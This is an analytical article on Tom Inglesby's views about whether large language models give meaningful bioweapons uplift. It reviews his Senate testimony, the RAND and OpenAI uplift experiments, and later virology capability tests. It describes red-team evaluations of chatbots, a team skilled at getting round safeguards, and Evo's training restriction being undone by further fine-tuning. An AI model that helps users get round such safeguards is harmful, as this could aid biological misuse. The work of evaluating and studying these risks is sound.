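# Tom Inglesby on whether large language models give meaningful bioweapons uplift

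## What is bioweapons uplift, and what did Inglesby say about it in 2023?

Bioweapons uplift is the extra ability an AI system gives a person trying to make or use a biological weapon, beyond what they could do with the internet and other existing sources. Since 2023, governments, AI companies and biosecurity researchers have argued over whether large language models (LLMs), the text-trained AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, give enough uplift to matter.

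Tom Inglesby is one of the people the US Congress has asked for an answer. He is a physician with a background in HIV care, and he directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a research group in Baltimore that works on epidemics and disasters. He also served as a senior adviser on the White House COVID-19 Rapid Response Team, according to *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale* (2024), the official record of a 2023 hearing where he testified before the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP).

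### Uplift as a comparison

The definition amounts to a subtraction. For a given person and a given task:

uplift = P(success with the AI system and existing sources) − P(success with existing sources alone)

Measured uplift depends on the baseline, the person and the task, as a harmless example shows. Suppose a history student and a vaccine engineer each take a written quiz on how factories make vaccines. The student scores 10 out of 100 from memory, 40 with a search engine, and 60 with a search engine and a chatbot. The chatbot's uplift is then 20 points, although a careless study that compared chatbot users with people who had no help would report 50. The engineer scores 95 in every condition, so the uplift is zero. If the task is instead to produce a batch of vaccine, the student fails with or without the chatbot, while the engineer perhaps saves a week because the chatbot helps find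 a fault in the procedure.

Nobody can say whether a model "gives uplift" without specifying who is getting help, with what task, and compared with what baseline. The person may be a novice with little or no laboratory training, or an expert with advanced training in the life sciences. The task may be planning, laboratory work or designing something new. The baseline is easy to forget because a chatbot's fluent answer looks impressive even if a search engine would have found the same information.

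In the best-known demonstration of 2023, a one-hour exercise, chatbots gave students without scientific training information relevant to obtaining pandemic pathogens. Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, described the exercise in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) and pointed out that no second group had tried to find the same information on the internet. The exercise therefore didn't measure how much the chatbots added to what students could have found online. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center cited the same exercise but found it unclear whether the LLMs of the day offered significant help. Its concern was mainly about future capabilities.

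### Chatbots, design tools and tacit knowledge

The debate involves two kinds of AI model, LLMs and biological design tools. Sandbrink introduced the second term for models that learn from biological data, such as protein sequences, and help to design new proteins or other biological agents. In his account, LLMs mostly widen access to existing know-how. They can pull together scattered sources, explain them at a beginner's level, and point out things the beginner did not know to ask about. Design tools mostly increase the worst harm that a skilled group could cause. He worried most about both improving together, because more people could then cause that greater harm.

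The division between LLMs and design tools is blurry. Sandbrink expected that LLMs might let people operate design tools in plain language, and that an LLM further trained on biological data could itself become the strongest design tool. Design tools might also help less skilled people if their designs ever worked at the first attempt without laboratory testing. In 2023 they were far from that, producing proteins with fairly simple, single functions. He called the risks he described "still largely speculative" and asked for studies comparing AI help with internet use.

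Both kinds of model produce information, but a weapon is a physical object. Much of what it takes to turn information into a weapon is tacit knowledge, the practical laboratory skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Historians of weapons programmes consider it important. The lead scientist of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult, had a doctorate in virology, but he failed at a laboratory step even though he had the written protocols for it.

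Sandbrink distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge, and how far AI can replace it depends on which kind is missing. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill, such as the feel of a laboratory instrument. A chatbot probably does little for it, though laboratory robots might one day make it less necessary. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that people could put into words but rarely do. "Communal" knowledge arises when specialists from several fields work together. He thought AI assistants could make the weak and communal kinds less of a barrier, and that one might have helped the cult's scientist past his obstacle. That last point is conjecture, and the cult had other reasons for failing. But whether a design comes from an expert with design tools or a novice with a chatbot, someone still has to build and test it, and a good score on a written test is rather weak evidence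 that the person who earned it could do so.

### The Senate testimony of 8 November 2023

Inglesby's main public statement of 2023 was his testimony at a Senate subcommittee hearing on AI in health care. He spoke mostly about pandemics, while the other three witnesses spoke mostly about insurers' algorithms, patient data and doctors' paperwork. Nine days before the hearing, President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, which directed federal agencies to study and reduce several risks from AI, including biological weapons. Much of Inglesby's testimony concerned what the order had left undone.

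In his written testimony, *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale*, Inglesby asked Congress to prioritize two risks. One was that AI could make it faster or simpler to bring back dangerous viruses that have died out or that exist only in research laboratories. The other was that AI could help someone create entirely new biological constructs able to start a pandemic. He calls such dangers high-consequence risks, a term that distinguishes them from small or local attacks. He wrote that he had seen people pay too little attention to high-consequence risks in earlier work on biological threats, and that he feared the same would happen with AI.

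Inglesby had already applied this ranking to risky pathogen research in laboratories. Three weeks before the hearing, he signed a comment to the White House science office, *Response to OSTP RFI on Policies for Oversight of DURC and P3CO*. In it, Inglesby, Cicero and colleagues (2023) asked the government to reserve its highest concern for experiments that could lead to uncontained spread of a new or more harmful pathogen. In his Senate testimony, Inglesby explicitly compared advanced AI models to that small class of experiments and said they call for the same caution.

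Inglesby said AI might "accelerate or simplify" the return of known viruses, and might "enable, accelerate, or simplify" the creation of new ones. These verbs matter for the question of uplift because accelerating or simplifying a task helps people who could perhaps already do it, while enabling it adds people who could not. He didn't say in the testimony which of these effects he thought more likely, or how large an effect would have to be to count. His center's current page on the subject, Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *AIxBio*, lists the same two harms but adds a threshold to each, referring to AI that would "greatly" accelerate the first or "substantially" enable the second.

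Inglesby seems to have been warning about where the technology was heading, though he did not rule out that the danger already existed. Near the start of his testimony, he wrote that LLMs and biological design tools, "taken together", could "now or in the foreseeable future" be misused to create such threats. A few pages later, when he discussed the evidence, he dropped the "now" and wrote that "preliminary evidence suggests" AI models could do this in the foreseeable future. In the spoken version, he warned of risks from "future generation AI models". He therefore mentioned a present danger only once, as a possibility, and gave no evidence for it. A later interview supports this reading. In The Cipher Brief's *Assessing the Dangers of AI and Biosecurity*, he said that models of both kinds did "not yet appear to be capable" of the designs that concerned him.

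In the strongest sentence of his testimony, Inglesby described evidence that his audience could not inspect. He said that early technical studies by nongovernmental research teams, on which he had been briefed, were "quite worrying". He did not name the teams or describe what they had tested, on whom, or against what baseline, and the sentence has no footnote, although the document has twenty-two. An expert's reaction to research in progress has some value, particularly in a field where people have good reasons to withhold details, but readers can learn very little from it about the studies' results. RAND and OpenAI published the first widely discussed experiments with a proper comparison group after the hearing.

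Inglesby wrote that more evaluation and study were "clearly needed" and that the assessments were still under way. Measured against the definition of uplift, his testimony has other gaps. He discussed chatbots and design tools together, without giving a separate verdict on LLMs. He referred to "malicious actors" without separating novices from experts, and he did not compare AI with a search engine. He also put no number on the danger. When Senator John Hickenlooper asked how he would assess the level of risk if Congress set no guardrails, he explained how a malicious buyer could exploit the lack of mandatory checks on DNA orders, according to the Senate HELP Committee record, but did not say how large the threat was.

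### What he asked Congress to do

Inglesby made three requests in his testimony. The first concerned synthesis screening, in which manufacturers of made-to-order DNA and RNA check both the order and the customer. The executive order required only federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. Inglesby asked Congress to give the Department of Health and Human Services the power to extend the rule to every buyer in the United States, with a way to verify that companies comply. He acknowledged that this would have limited reach because about 60% of the market for synthetic genes lay outside North America, and he also urged the executive branch to seek an international agreement.

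A footnote to this part of the testimony cites a statement written by the global health official Mark Dybul. The statement came out of a 2023 meeting in Bellagio, Italy, convened by Helena, an organisation that runs projects on global problems. It called for mandatory DNA screening to protect the "digital to physical frontier", and nearly the same phrase appears in the testimony. Helena's account of the project, *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2024), lists Senate testimony among the things the statement influenced and links to Inglesby's. He drew on the statement, but the account does not name him as a participant, so it is unclear whether he attended the meeting. Helena was blunter than Inglesby about uplift. It described the student exercise that Sandbrink had criticised and said that the chatbots' instructions could not enable an untrained person to engineer a pandemic pathogen "today".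 It added that the students might have got the same results without AI, given more training and time.

Inglesby's second request was for a rapid report on whether the executive order dealt adequately with the worst biological risks. The order already called for several studies, but it did not require agencies to send them to Congress, and none of them clearly prioritized pandemic-scale harm. He said in answer to Senator Ed Markey, who chaired the hearing, that such a report would give Congress "a stronger sense of what are the risks".

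Inglesby's third request went furthest. The order required companies to report the results of any red-team exercises they ran, in which testers play the attacker to see what a system would let them do, but it did not require them to run any. Inglesby wanted Congress to make testing compulsory for anyone who develops a model with significant potential for misuse, including universities and individuals, and to have a government agency audit the models. The agency would also advise Congress on what powers it needed if a model failed, such as the power to pause development. Soon afterwards, following a meeting on 29 November with officials and six AI companies, his center similarly called for mandatory practices and oversight for highly capable models, and for legal accountability for developers (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2023). The document gives only the center's views, and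 the meeting did not seek consensus.

Inglesby called for early testing because some releases cannot be reversed. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it or add safeguards after discovering a problem. But once a model is "wholly open source" and on the internet, he wrote, nobody can recall it, citing the leak of Meta's Llama model as an example. He warned that "we will only have one chance to get it right for each release." Testing has to come before release because afterwards it can only show what has already gone wrong.

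None of this requires proof that LLMs give uplift. The argument about open models needs only a real chance that some future model will give it, since release is permanent. Screening would be worth having even if chatbots were useless to attackers, because it stops a dangerous order wherever the buyer got the idea. The request for a report is a request for evidence. Compulsory testing and audits are harder to justify on possibility alone, because developers would bear the cost whether or not the danger was real, and how much cost is reasonable depends on how likely the danger is. Senator Roger Marshall, the subcommittee's senior Republican, raised roughly this point when he asked the witnesses what Congress should avoid doing so as not to hold back innovation. According to the Senate HELP Committee record, Inglesby replied that Congress should stay focused on the most serious risks, because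 a major failure could itself derail the AI companies for a long time.

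## How did Inglesby read the RAND and OpenAI studies?

Within three months of Inglesby's testimony, RAND and OpenAI each published an experiment that included a group with only internet access, which the 2023 student exercise had lacked. Neither found a statistically significant advantage for people who also had an LLM. In a 2024 preprint, Inglesby and six co-authors accepted those results but argued against inferring much from them about later models. His reading of the studies is known only from co-authored work, so the wording cannot be credited to him alone.

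### The RAND exercise

RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran a red-team exercise in which small teams planned a biological attack. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, January 2024) reported the results. The main comparison involved twelve teams of three people, ideally a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew LLMs. Three teams worked on each of four fictional scenarios. One had only the internet, and the other two also had a chatbot, either LLM A or LLM B, whose real names RAND did not disclose. RAND assigned the teams at random and gave them seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per member.

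Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, then marked each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored the plans separately, met for two days to argue over their differences, and scored them again. RAND combined each plan's biological score B and operational score O into one measure of viability:

viability = √(B × O)

This formula, a geometric mean, penalises lopsided plans. A plan with two scores of 3 gets 3.0, while a plan with a 5 and a 1 gets 2.2, although the ordinary average is 3 in both cases. That seems right for an attack, which fails if either half fails.

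No plan earned a "satisfactory" score, with or without a chatbot. Internet-only teams averaged 3.52, and teams with a chatbot averaged lower, at 3.30. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if chatbots made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time.

The teams' comments help explain the result. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to Google. LLM B answered more freely, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. RAND therefore tested chatbots with their safeguards on, and Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that they had not examined models without safeguards.

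RAND ran three extra teams, all with chatbots. Two had little experience of biology or LLMs, and they finished last and third from last among the fifteen. The third, whose members were skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards, finished first, but RAND credited their careful reading of the scientific literature, and their plan had skipped the group discussion that lowered other teams' scores. None of the three had an internet-only counterpart with the same background, so their scores don't measure how much a chatbot helps a novice. RAND inferred that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had access to an LLM.

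### The OpenAI experiment

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, tested individuals. Its *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 experts, who had doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students, who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people in each group to use the internet alone and the other 25 to use the internet plus GPT-4, its leading model at the time. The experts with GPT-4 got a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students with GPT-4 got the standard version.

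Every participant completed five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. They scored each answer out of 10 for accuracy (whether it had the key steps), completeness (whether it had the necessary detail) and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how hard participants found it.

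Average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts with GPT-4 and 0.25 points higher for students. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, although OpenAI cautioned that this might only reflect the chatbot's tendency to write long answers. Innovation, time and difficulty did not clearly change.

None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction. Researchers use this correction when they run many tests at once, because some results will look significant by chance. With twenty independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. The correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each result needs stronger evidence to count as significant. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only one tested. It summarized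 the results by saying that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

### How large an effect could the studies have missed?

Inglesby responded to the studies in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024). He is the paper's corresponding author and is listed last, usually the senior researcher's place in biomedical papers. He and his co-authors wrote that, because the studies were few and limited in scope, this early research "should not be considered definitive or predictive" of models released in the coming months and years.

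Whether a study is definitive depends partly on its statistical power, meaning its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For two groups of n people each, the smallest difference that a study will detect 80% of the time is roughly

2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations

where a standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual bar for significance, and 0.84, the extra margin needed to clear that bar four times out of five. With 25 people per group, the formula gives about 0.8 standard deviations.

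If scores on the quiz on vaccine manufacture had a standard deviation of 20 points, a study with 25 people per group would reliably detect a chatbot that added 16 points, or 0.8 standard deviations. It would detect a 10-point gain only about four times in ten, and detecting that gain reliably would take roughly 63 people per group. OpenAI tested only for improvement, which lowers the smallest reliably detectable effect from 0.8 standard deviations to about 0.7, but correcting for ten comparisons would raise it to about 1.0. OpenAI acknowledged that its sample allowed it to detect only very large effects.

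RAND's sample was even smaller. Mouton and colleagues estimated that the study could detect a change of about one point in viability, so it was likely to detect an effect only if a chatbot raised the average plan's score from about 3.5 to 4.5.

The preprint is right that both studies could have missed a moderate effect, but it understates how unlikely RAND's data make a large one. RAND's published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. Even at the top of that range, the average plan would have scored about 4.3, still in the band RAND labelled "problematic". Chatbots of summer 2023 with their safeguards on therefore look unlikely to have dramatically improved such teams' plans.

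The preprint also makes a small citation error. For RAND's result, it cites an interim report from October 2023 instead of the January report that contains the comparison. When RAND announced the interim findings, it wrote that "it remains to be seen" whether LLMs added to the threat from information already online. The error doesn't affect the argument, but readers who follow the reference won't find the result.

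### The rise in experts' scores

Besides calling the studies inconclusive, Pannu and colleagues noted that experts with GPT-4 had improved their accuracy on "all five surveyed metrics of bioweapons planning", though not significantly. They wrote that, assuming exponential progress continued, this suggested future models could offer advantages over current methods.

The phrase about five metrics does not match OpenAI's report, which measured accuracy, completeness, innovation, time and difficulty and found no gain on the last three. The phrase almost certainly refers to the study's five tasks, and if so, the claim is probably correct. OpenAI reported higher accuracy on "almost all tasks" across experts and students. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University whose essay on the study the preprint cites, found that more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without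 it on all five tasks.

A sceptic can fairly reply that a non-significant rise is not evidence of uplift, since chance pushes scores up about as often as down. The preprint is also inconsistent: it discounts the absence of a significant effect because the studies were small, but treats a rise in one of those same small samples as support for its concern. It does not mention that RAND's teams scored slightly lower with chatbots.

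Marcus thought the rise deserved more weight. In his view, the Bonferroni correction is meant for researchers who search through many unrelated results, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. He added that if GPT-4 had no effect, experts would have a 1 in 32 chance of doing better on all five tasks, the same as the chance of five coin tosses all landing tails.

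The coin comparison overstates the evidence because it treats the five tasks as independent. The same people did all five, so if chance had put a few stronger biologists in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to come out ahead on every task. Marcus also pointed to one task on which four of 25 experts succeeded with GPT-4 and only one of 25 without it. But if five successes fell at random among 50 experts, at least four would land in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

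His complaint about the correction is stronger, and OpenAI's own footnote supports it. But choosing which test matters after seeing the data also risks error, and Marcus asked for a repeat with more experts and a single test fixed in advance. Until someone runs one, the rise is a reason to investigate further, but rather weak evidence of a modest effect. Even if the effect is real, it applies to experts looking up information with a version of GPT-4 that the public could not use.

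Extending that rise to future models requires a forecast, and the preprint offered little support for its forecast. For the assumption of exponential progress, its authors cited a *New York Times* podcast episode about the views of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. In the same passage, they wrote that nobody could project with confidence how much LLMs would improve. Such a forecast may still justify testing new models, which is mostly what they wanted, but it does not make the 2024 results evidence of uplift.

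The peer-reviewed version is more careful. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) dropped the sentence about experts' scores and replaced the phrase "definitive or predictive" with a statement that the number and scope of the studies make it "challenging" to use them for predictions. They also replaced the podcast with a technical paper on how language models improve with scale. But they dropped the statement that neither study found a significant improvement, so readers of the 2025 paper learn that the studies were limited but not what they found. Sceptics regard those results as important. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a sceptical paper from 2024, for example, lists both studies as finding no significant uplift.

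Later work on the forecast is mixed. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded that models could already guide motivated users. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) confirmed material uplift for non-experts only in planning radiological attacks.

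### Better experiments or a different question?

Matthew Walsh had also warned against treating the two studies as conclusive. In an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 2024, Walsh (2024) argued that the same differences in score could have been significant with many more participants. He also thought that both organisations had claimed too much. RAND had announced that LLMs do not increase the risk of an attack, when it had measured only the quality of plans. (The report itself is more cautious: its authors wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".)

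Walsh looked more closely than Inglesby's group at what the scores might leave out. Two RAND plans could score badly for different reasons, and knowing those reasons might help defenders. Under OpenAI's marking scheme, someone who missed an early step got no credit for correct later ones, so a nearly complete answer could score much like an empty one. He also criticised RAND for not naming its chatbots, since nobody could tell which kinds of model the result applied to. He wrongly claimed that OpenAI had used a single threat scenario, when it had based each of its five tasks on a different biological agent and process.

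Walsh mostly wanted better versions of these experiments, but Inglesby and his co-authors wanted researchers to ask a different question. In the preprint, they called the question of whether an AI tool increases the risk of "bioweapons planning" ambiguous, too narrow, and hard to apply to anything other than an LLM. They proposed asking whether a model meaningfully raises the likelihood of high-consequence risks, whatever the user's intentions. That question would cover laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

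They had good grounds for calling the old question ambiguous. RAND's experts judged whole plans, including security and logistics, while OpenAI's markers checked written answers against a list of steps, and people cited both as tests of planning. Neither study measured whether anyone could carry out a plan. Pannu and colleagues observed that an attacker would also need equipment, time and tacit knowledge. A chatbot could therefore help in the laboratory in ways the studies didn't measure, but better plans also might not lead to more attacks. OpenAI found that step-by-step information was easy to get online without AI, and inferred from the historical rarity of bioterrorism that access to information is probably not the main obstacle.

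The preprint also objected that all this work had tested LLMs, and that none of the studies had examined biological design tools, alone or combined with chatbots and laboratory robots. This was true of both the RAND and OpenAI studies, and OpenAI had even switched off GPT-4's web browsing and data analysis for security reasons. But the lack of a test doesn't indicate what one would find. OpenAI also gave a reason to treat results on planning as an early signal. It thought models were unlikely to help create new threats before they could speed up the search for information on known ones. If so, a weak result on known threats is mildly reassuring about new ones too, at least for the model tested.

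The preprint also comes close to defining "meaningful" uplift. It says that putting a number on how much acceleration is too much is difficult, but that the underlying aim is to learn whether a model meaningfully increases the number of bad actors who could use it for high-consequence misuse. By that standard, the number of people who go from failing to succeeding matters more than the average score. OpenAI came closer to measuring this when it counted participants who scored at least 8 out of 10. It found small increases on almost all tasks, none of them significant, and did not know whether a score of 8 corresponded to any real ability to cause harm.

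For this reason Inglesby and his co-authors wanted developers to set thresholds before testing and to decide then what they would do if a model crossed one. They surveyed the public statements of twelve AI developers as of March 2024 and found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published both a detailed method and specific thresholds. Anthropic's threshold called for a discussion with experts if people without advanced training became more than 25% more accurate on a set of weapons-related questions than they were with Google alone. Inglesby and his co-authors did not propose a number of their own.

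Inglesby kept pressing for more tests that autumn, this time with two RAND researchers. In the *Nature* comment *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) described a new evaluation at Los Alamos National Laboratory of whether GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, could help people with standard laboratory tasks. They called it one of only "a handful of efforts" and argued that much more was needed, including a government decision on which risks deserve the most attention.

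## Whom does he think AI helps, and did his answer change as models improved?

In late 2024, Inglesby was more worried about trained scientists using AI than about complete beginners using it. In April 2025, he said AI would let many people with much less training work with viruses. His emphasis shifted, although the two statements are compatible.

### Trained people first

Inglesby gave his fullest answer in the interview with The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. The interview must have taken place between October and December 2024, because he referred to that year's Nobel Prizes for work on AI and proteins. The interviewer asked how easily a would-be terrorist could create a dangerous pathogen. Inglesby said that AI suddenly enabling "someone without any training at all" to create one "isn't my dominant concern today", because that person would still need to know how to work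 in a laboratory. He thought this might change.

He worried more about people who already had the skills. Hundreds of thousands of scientists worldwide have a master's degree or a doctorate, he said, and a government with a secret weapons programme could combine their skills with AI to simplify its work. He also wondered whether a state might let an allied armed group use a biological weapon, but he knew of no evidence that any state had.

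This order of concern makes sense if laboratory skill is the main obstacle, since a tool that lowers barriers first helps the people who have the fewest left. But uplift is harder to demonstrate for a state programme than for a beginner, because a government can already hire experts. AI helps those experts only if it saves them time or produces a design they could not have made. In OpenAI's experiment, the closest published evidence from 2024, biologists with doctorates gained no significant advantage from GPT-4. Inglesby offered no evidence in the interview that AI had already helped a weapons programme.

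He also described a danger that involves no malicious user. An AI model might predict that a new virus would cause a pandemic, and a well-meaning scientist might then make the virus to test the prediction. Inglesby wanted clear rules for turning a computer design into a living organism, and said that the world had none, although some countries had guidance.

His reassurance about beginners was temporary because of cloud laboratories, which customers use remotely and robots increasingly run. He said these laboratories did not yet have the technical skill for the work that worried him, "but they will get there", and that people would then be less and less involved. If beginners' main obstacle is that they can't do the laboratory work, a capable robot could do it for them even if chatbots stopped improving.

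Some pieces of Inglesby's forecast have since arrived. Jassi Pannu, a physician at his center and the first author of several of his papers, described them to a House subcommittee in December 2025. In her written testimony, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (Pannu, 2025), she cited a test called ABC-Bench, on which the best LLMs beat most human experts at tasks such as managing robotic laboratory equipment. The team behind the test found that the models' code ran in a real laboratory. Pannu also noted a $47 million federal contract for a fully autonomous microbiology laboratory. These developments make Inglesby's forecast more plausible, but operating a robot for a routine task is still much simpler than the work he had in mind.

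### Design tools and the people who use them

Inglesby feared that LLMs would make it easier to re-create viruses already known to be dangerous, and that biological design tools would produce variants for which no vaccine or medicine exists. As of late 2024, he thought neither kind of model could yet produce the designs he feared most.

*AI and biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, 2024), a policy article in *Science* that lists Inglesby last, explained why design tools fell short. It said that the models of the day gave only a blurry picture of new bacterial genomes and that scientists still had to check the results in a laboratory. A model trained only on pathogens found in nature may also struggle to design one with very different properties. Getting past that limit would require large amounts of new experimental data, which nobody had an automated way to produce at scale. The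 article concluded that biological models "may not be able to substantially contribute" to creating pandemic pathogens "today", but that the ingredients for models that could "may already exist or soon will".

Inglesby and his co-authors proposed mandatory testing before release, but only for a narrow class of biological models. A model would qualify if its developer used either very large amounts of computing power and biological data, or less computing power but especially sensitive data that few others could obtain. Their example of very large computing power was more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure in President Biden's executive order.

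That threshold would have covered almost no biological models. The largest in August 2025 was Evo 2, according to Inglesby's colleague Melissa Hopkins in her commentary *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. Its developers had used 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations, about 1/44 of the example threshold. In practice, the rule would have depended on the test for sensitive data. But Bloomfield and colleagues asked that regulators be free to revise the definition as the technology changed.

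They gave a good example of why the data matter. The developers of the first Evo model tried to prevent misuse by training it without data on viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. Within weeks of its release, other scientists had trained the model further on viruses that infect humans. Those viruses were harmless, but the case showed that people with the right skills can cheaply undo this kind of safeguard once a model is public.

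The *Science* proposal covered biological models, not chatbots. But Anita Cicero, Inglesby's colleague and co-author, told TIME that reviews before release should, at a minimum, cover both design tools and highly capable LLMs. In a November 2024 *Nature* comment, Pannu and colleagues discussed a test of an LLM, GPT-4o, and called AI-assisted biological research "still unpredictable".

By May 2025, Inglesby and his co-authors were paying more attention to how chatbots might widen access to design tools. In the peer-reviewed paper published that month, Pannu, Inglesby and colleagues reported early signs that LLMs could help people use biological models for complex tasks, which they expected would let "less experienced researchers" use increasingly powerful tools. Sandbrink had predicted much the same in 2023, but developers were now building chatbot interfaces for protein design software. Inglesby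 and his co-authors still thought most of the danger lay in the future. They wrote that scientists had fully realised and validated only one of their examples of AI capabilities that would be cause for concern.

The people in this forecast are still researchers with some training, though they have less experience than today's users. The paper appeared in May 2025, but its authors last consulted their online sources in March, so they had probably finished most of it before the test results that prompted Inglesby's best-known remark.

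### The virology test and his response

On 15 March 2025, Inglesby and two colleagues advised the Trump administration on its AI plan. In *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment*, Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby (2025) wrote that the leading models "do not yet present capabilities that could lead to high-consequence biological harms". They expected rapid progress over the next year or two because of better reasoning, autonomous agents, reliable robots and larger biological models. They wrote that in the "very near future" AI could reduce the expertise and resources an attacker needs and increase the harm an attack might do.

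About five weeks later, researchers from SecureBio (a pandemic-prevention nonprofit), the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and a Brazilian university released the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of very difficult questions about practical laboratory work. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks for the most likely cause. The researchers chose problems that a quick internet search could not solve, and wanted to cover know-how that scientists usually pick up from colleagues. Much of that know-how is what Sandbrink called "weak" tacit knowledge.

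Chow reported for TIME magazine, in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* (2025), that virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already passed the experts' average, scoring 26.9% in its June 2024 version and 33.6% in its October 2024 version. So chatbots could already outscore virologists on these questions when Inglesby told The Cipher Brief that beginners were not his main concern. The change in April 2025 was partly in what models could do and partly in what people knew about them.

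The researchers compared experts with models working alone, not with people using models, so the test did not measure uplift. A beginner using a model might misdescribe the problem, fail to recognise a wrong answer, or understand a correct answer but lack the manual skill to act on it.

The scores also show that a model can outperform experts and still be an unreliable guide. Suppose a trainee at a vaccine factory meets three faults, each as hard as a question on the test, and gets one piece of advice about each. If the errors are independent, advice from o3 would be right all three times in about 8% of cases (0.438³), compared with about 1% for the average virologist (0.221³). These numbers do not estimate anyone's chance of success, because real faults are often easier than questions chosen for their difficulty, and people can try again.

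Inglesby's response in TIME was less cautious than the March submission. He told Chow that "a lot more people in the world with a lot less training" would be able to manage and manipulate viruses. He welcomed some of this, saying that AI could help scientists in countries that lacked such skills do valuable work on local diseases. But without safeguards, a model that can supply the skills a scientist in a poorly equipped laboratory lacks can probably also supply them to someone who intends harm.

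He also said "there should be a requirement" to evaluate each new LLM before release, to ensure that it could not cause harm on the scale of a pandemic. Under the voluntary system, he said, the "most virtuous" companies paid for safety work while others could skip it, and the public could not see what was happening. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, was more hopeful about self-regulation. He told Chow that companies could feasibly adopt safeguards themselves, although some might be slow to do so.

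The companies' reactions to the test support Inglesby's complaint about unevenness. OpenAI said it had added safeguards to its newest models, which blocked 98.7% of unsafe conversations about biology in a thousand-hour test. Anthropic had published its models' scores without proposing specific measures in response. Elon Musk's xAI had written that it would "potentially utilize" certain safeguards, and Google declined to comment. But Inglesby's standard is hard to apply literally, because no test can guarantee that a model will never contribute to a pandemic. The thresholds that he and his co-authors asked developers to set in advance are more workable.

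### Did he change his mind?

"No training at all" and "a lot less training" describe different people. Many people, such as biology graduates and laboratory technicians, have more relevant education than the general public but less than a virologist with a doctorate. Inglesby could consistently think that AI would soon help this middle group but would not yet guide a complete beginner through the whole process.

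The 2025 remark is also a forecast, since Inglesby said that people "will be able" to do this, not that they already could. A quick reader may credit him with the stronger claim because the quotation in the article follows Chow's statement that bad-faith actors can "now" use AI in this way. The context also differed, as Inglesby was answering a question about terrorists in 2024 and commenting on a test of laboratory problem-solving in 2025.

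His view may still have shifted. In 2024, he played down the danger from beginners because they lacked laboratory skills, and the new test suggested that chatbots could supply some of that know-how. He could reasonably have lowered his estimate of how much training an attacker needs. But he has never published such an estimate, or a probability that AI-assisted misuse will succeed, so nobody can check whether his estimate changed or by how much.

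His emphasis clearly shifted from skilled people who might misuse AI to the number of less skilled people it might help. His warnings also became more urgent. In late 2024, he said it was very hard to predict when the risks would arise. In March 2025, he and his colleagues wrote about what AI "could" do in the very near future, and in April he said what it "will" do.

His main policy requests have hardly changed. He has put pandemic-scale harm first since his 2023 testimony, when he also asked for compulsory testing. In the 2024 interview, he wanted "probably requirements at some level, not just guidance". In the March 2025 submission, Hopkins and colleagues did not include compulsory testing among their four main recommendations. They asked the government to develop testing methods and standards, and stressed that good standards help American companies compete. A month later, Inglesby again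 called for compulsory testing, so the softer submission probably reflects its audience more than a change of mind.

### The companies' assessments in 2025

Within two months of his remark, Anthropic and OpenAI had also become more worried about people with limited training. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a small uplift trial in which participants wrote plans related to acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%, according to the system card, a technical report on the model. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for dangerous help, and released it with stricter safeguards as a precaution.

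In June, OpenAI warned in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected coming models to reach the "High" level of its risk framework. A model at that level can give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known biological threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field, and Anthropic's threshold similarly covers people with something like an undergraduate science degree. Both companies were therefore worried about roughly the middle group in Inglesby's TIME remark, not people with no training.

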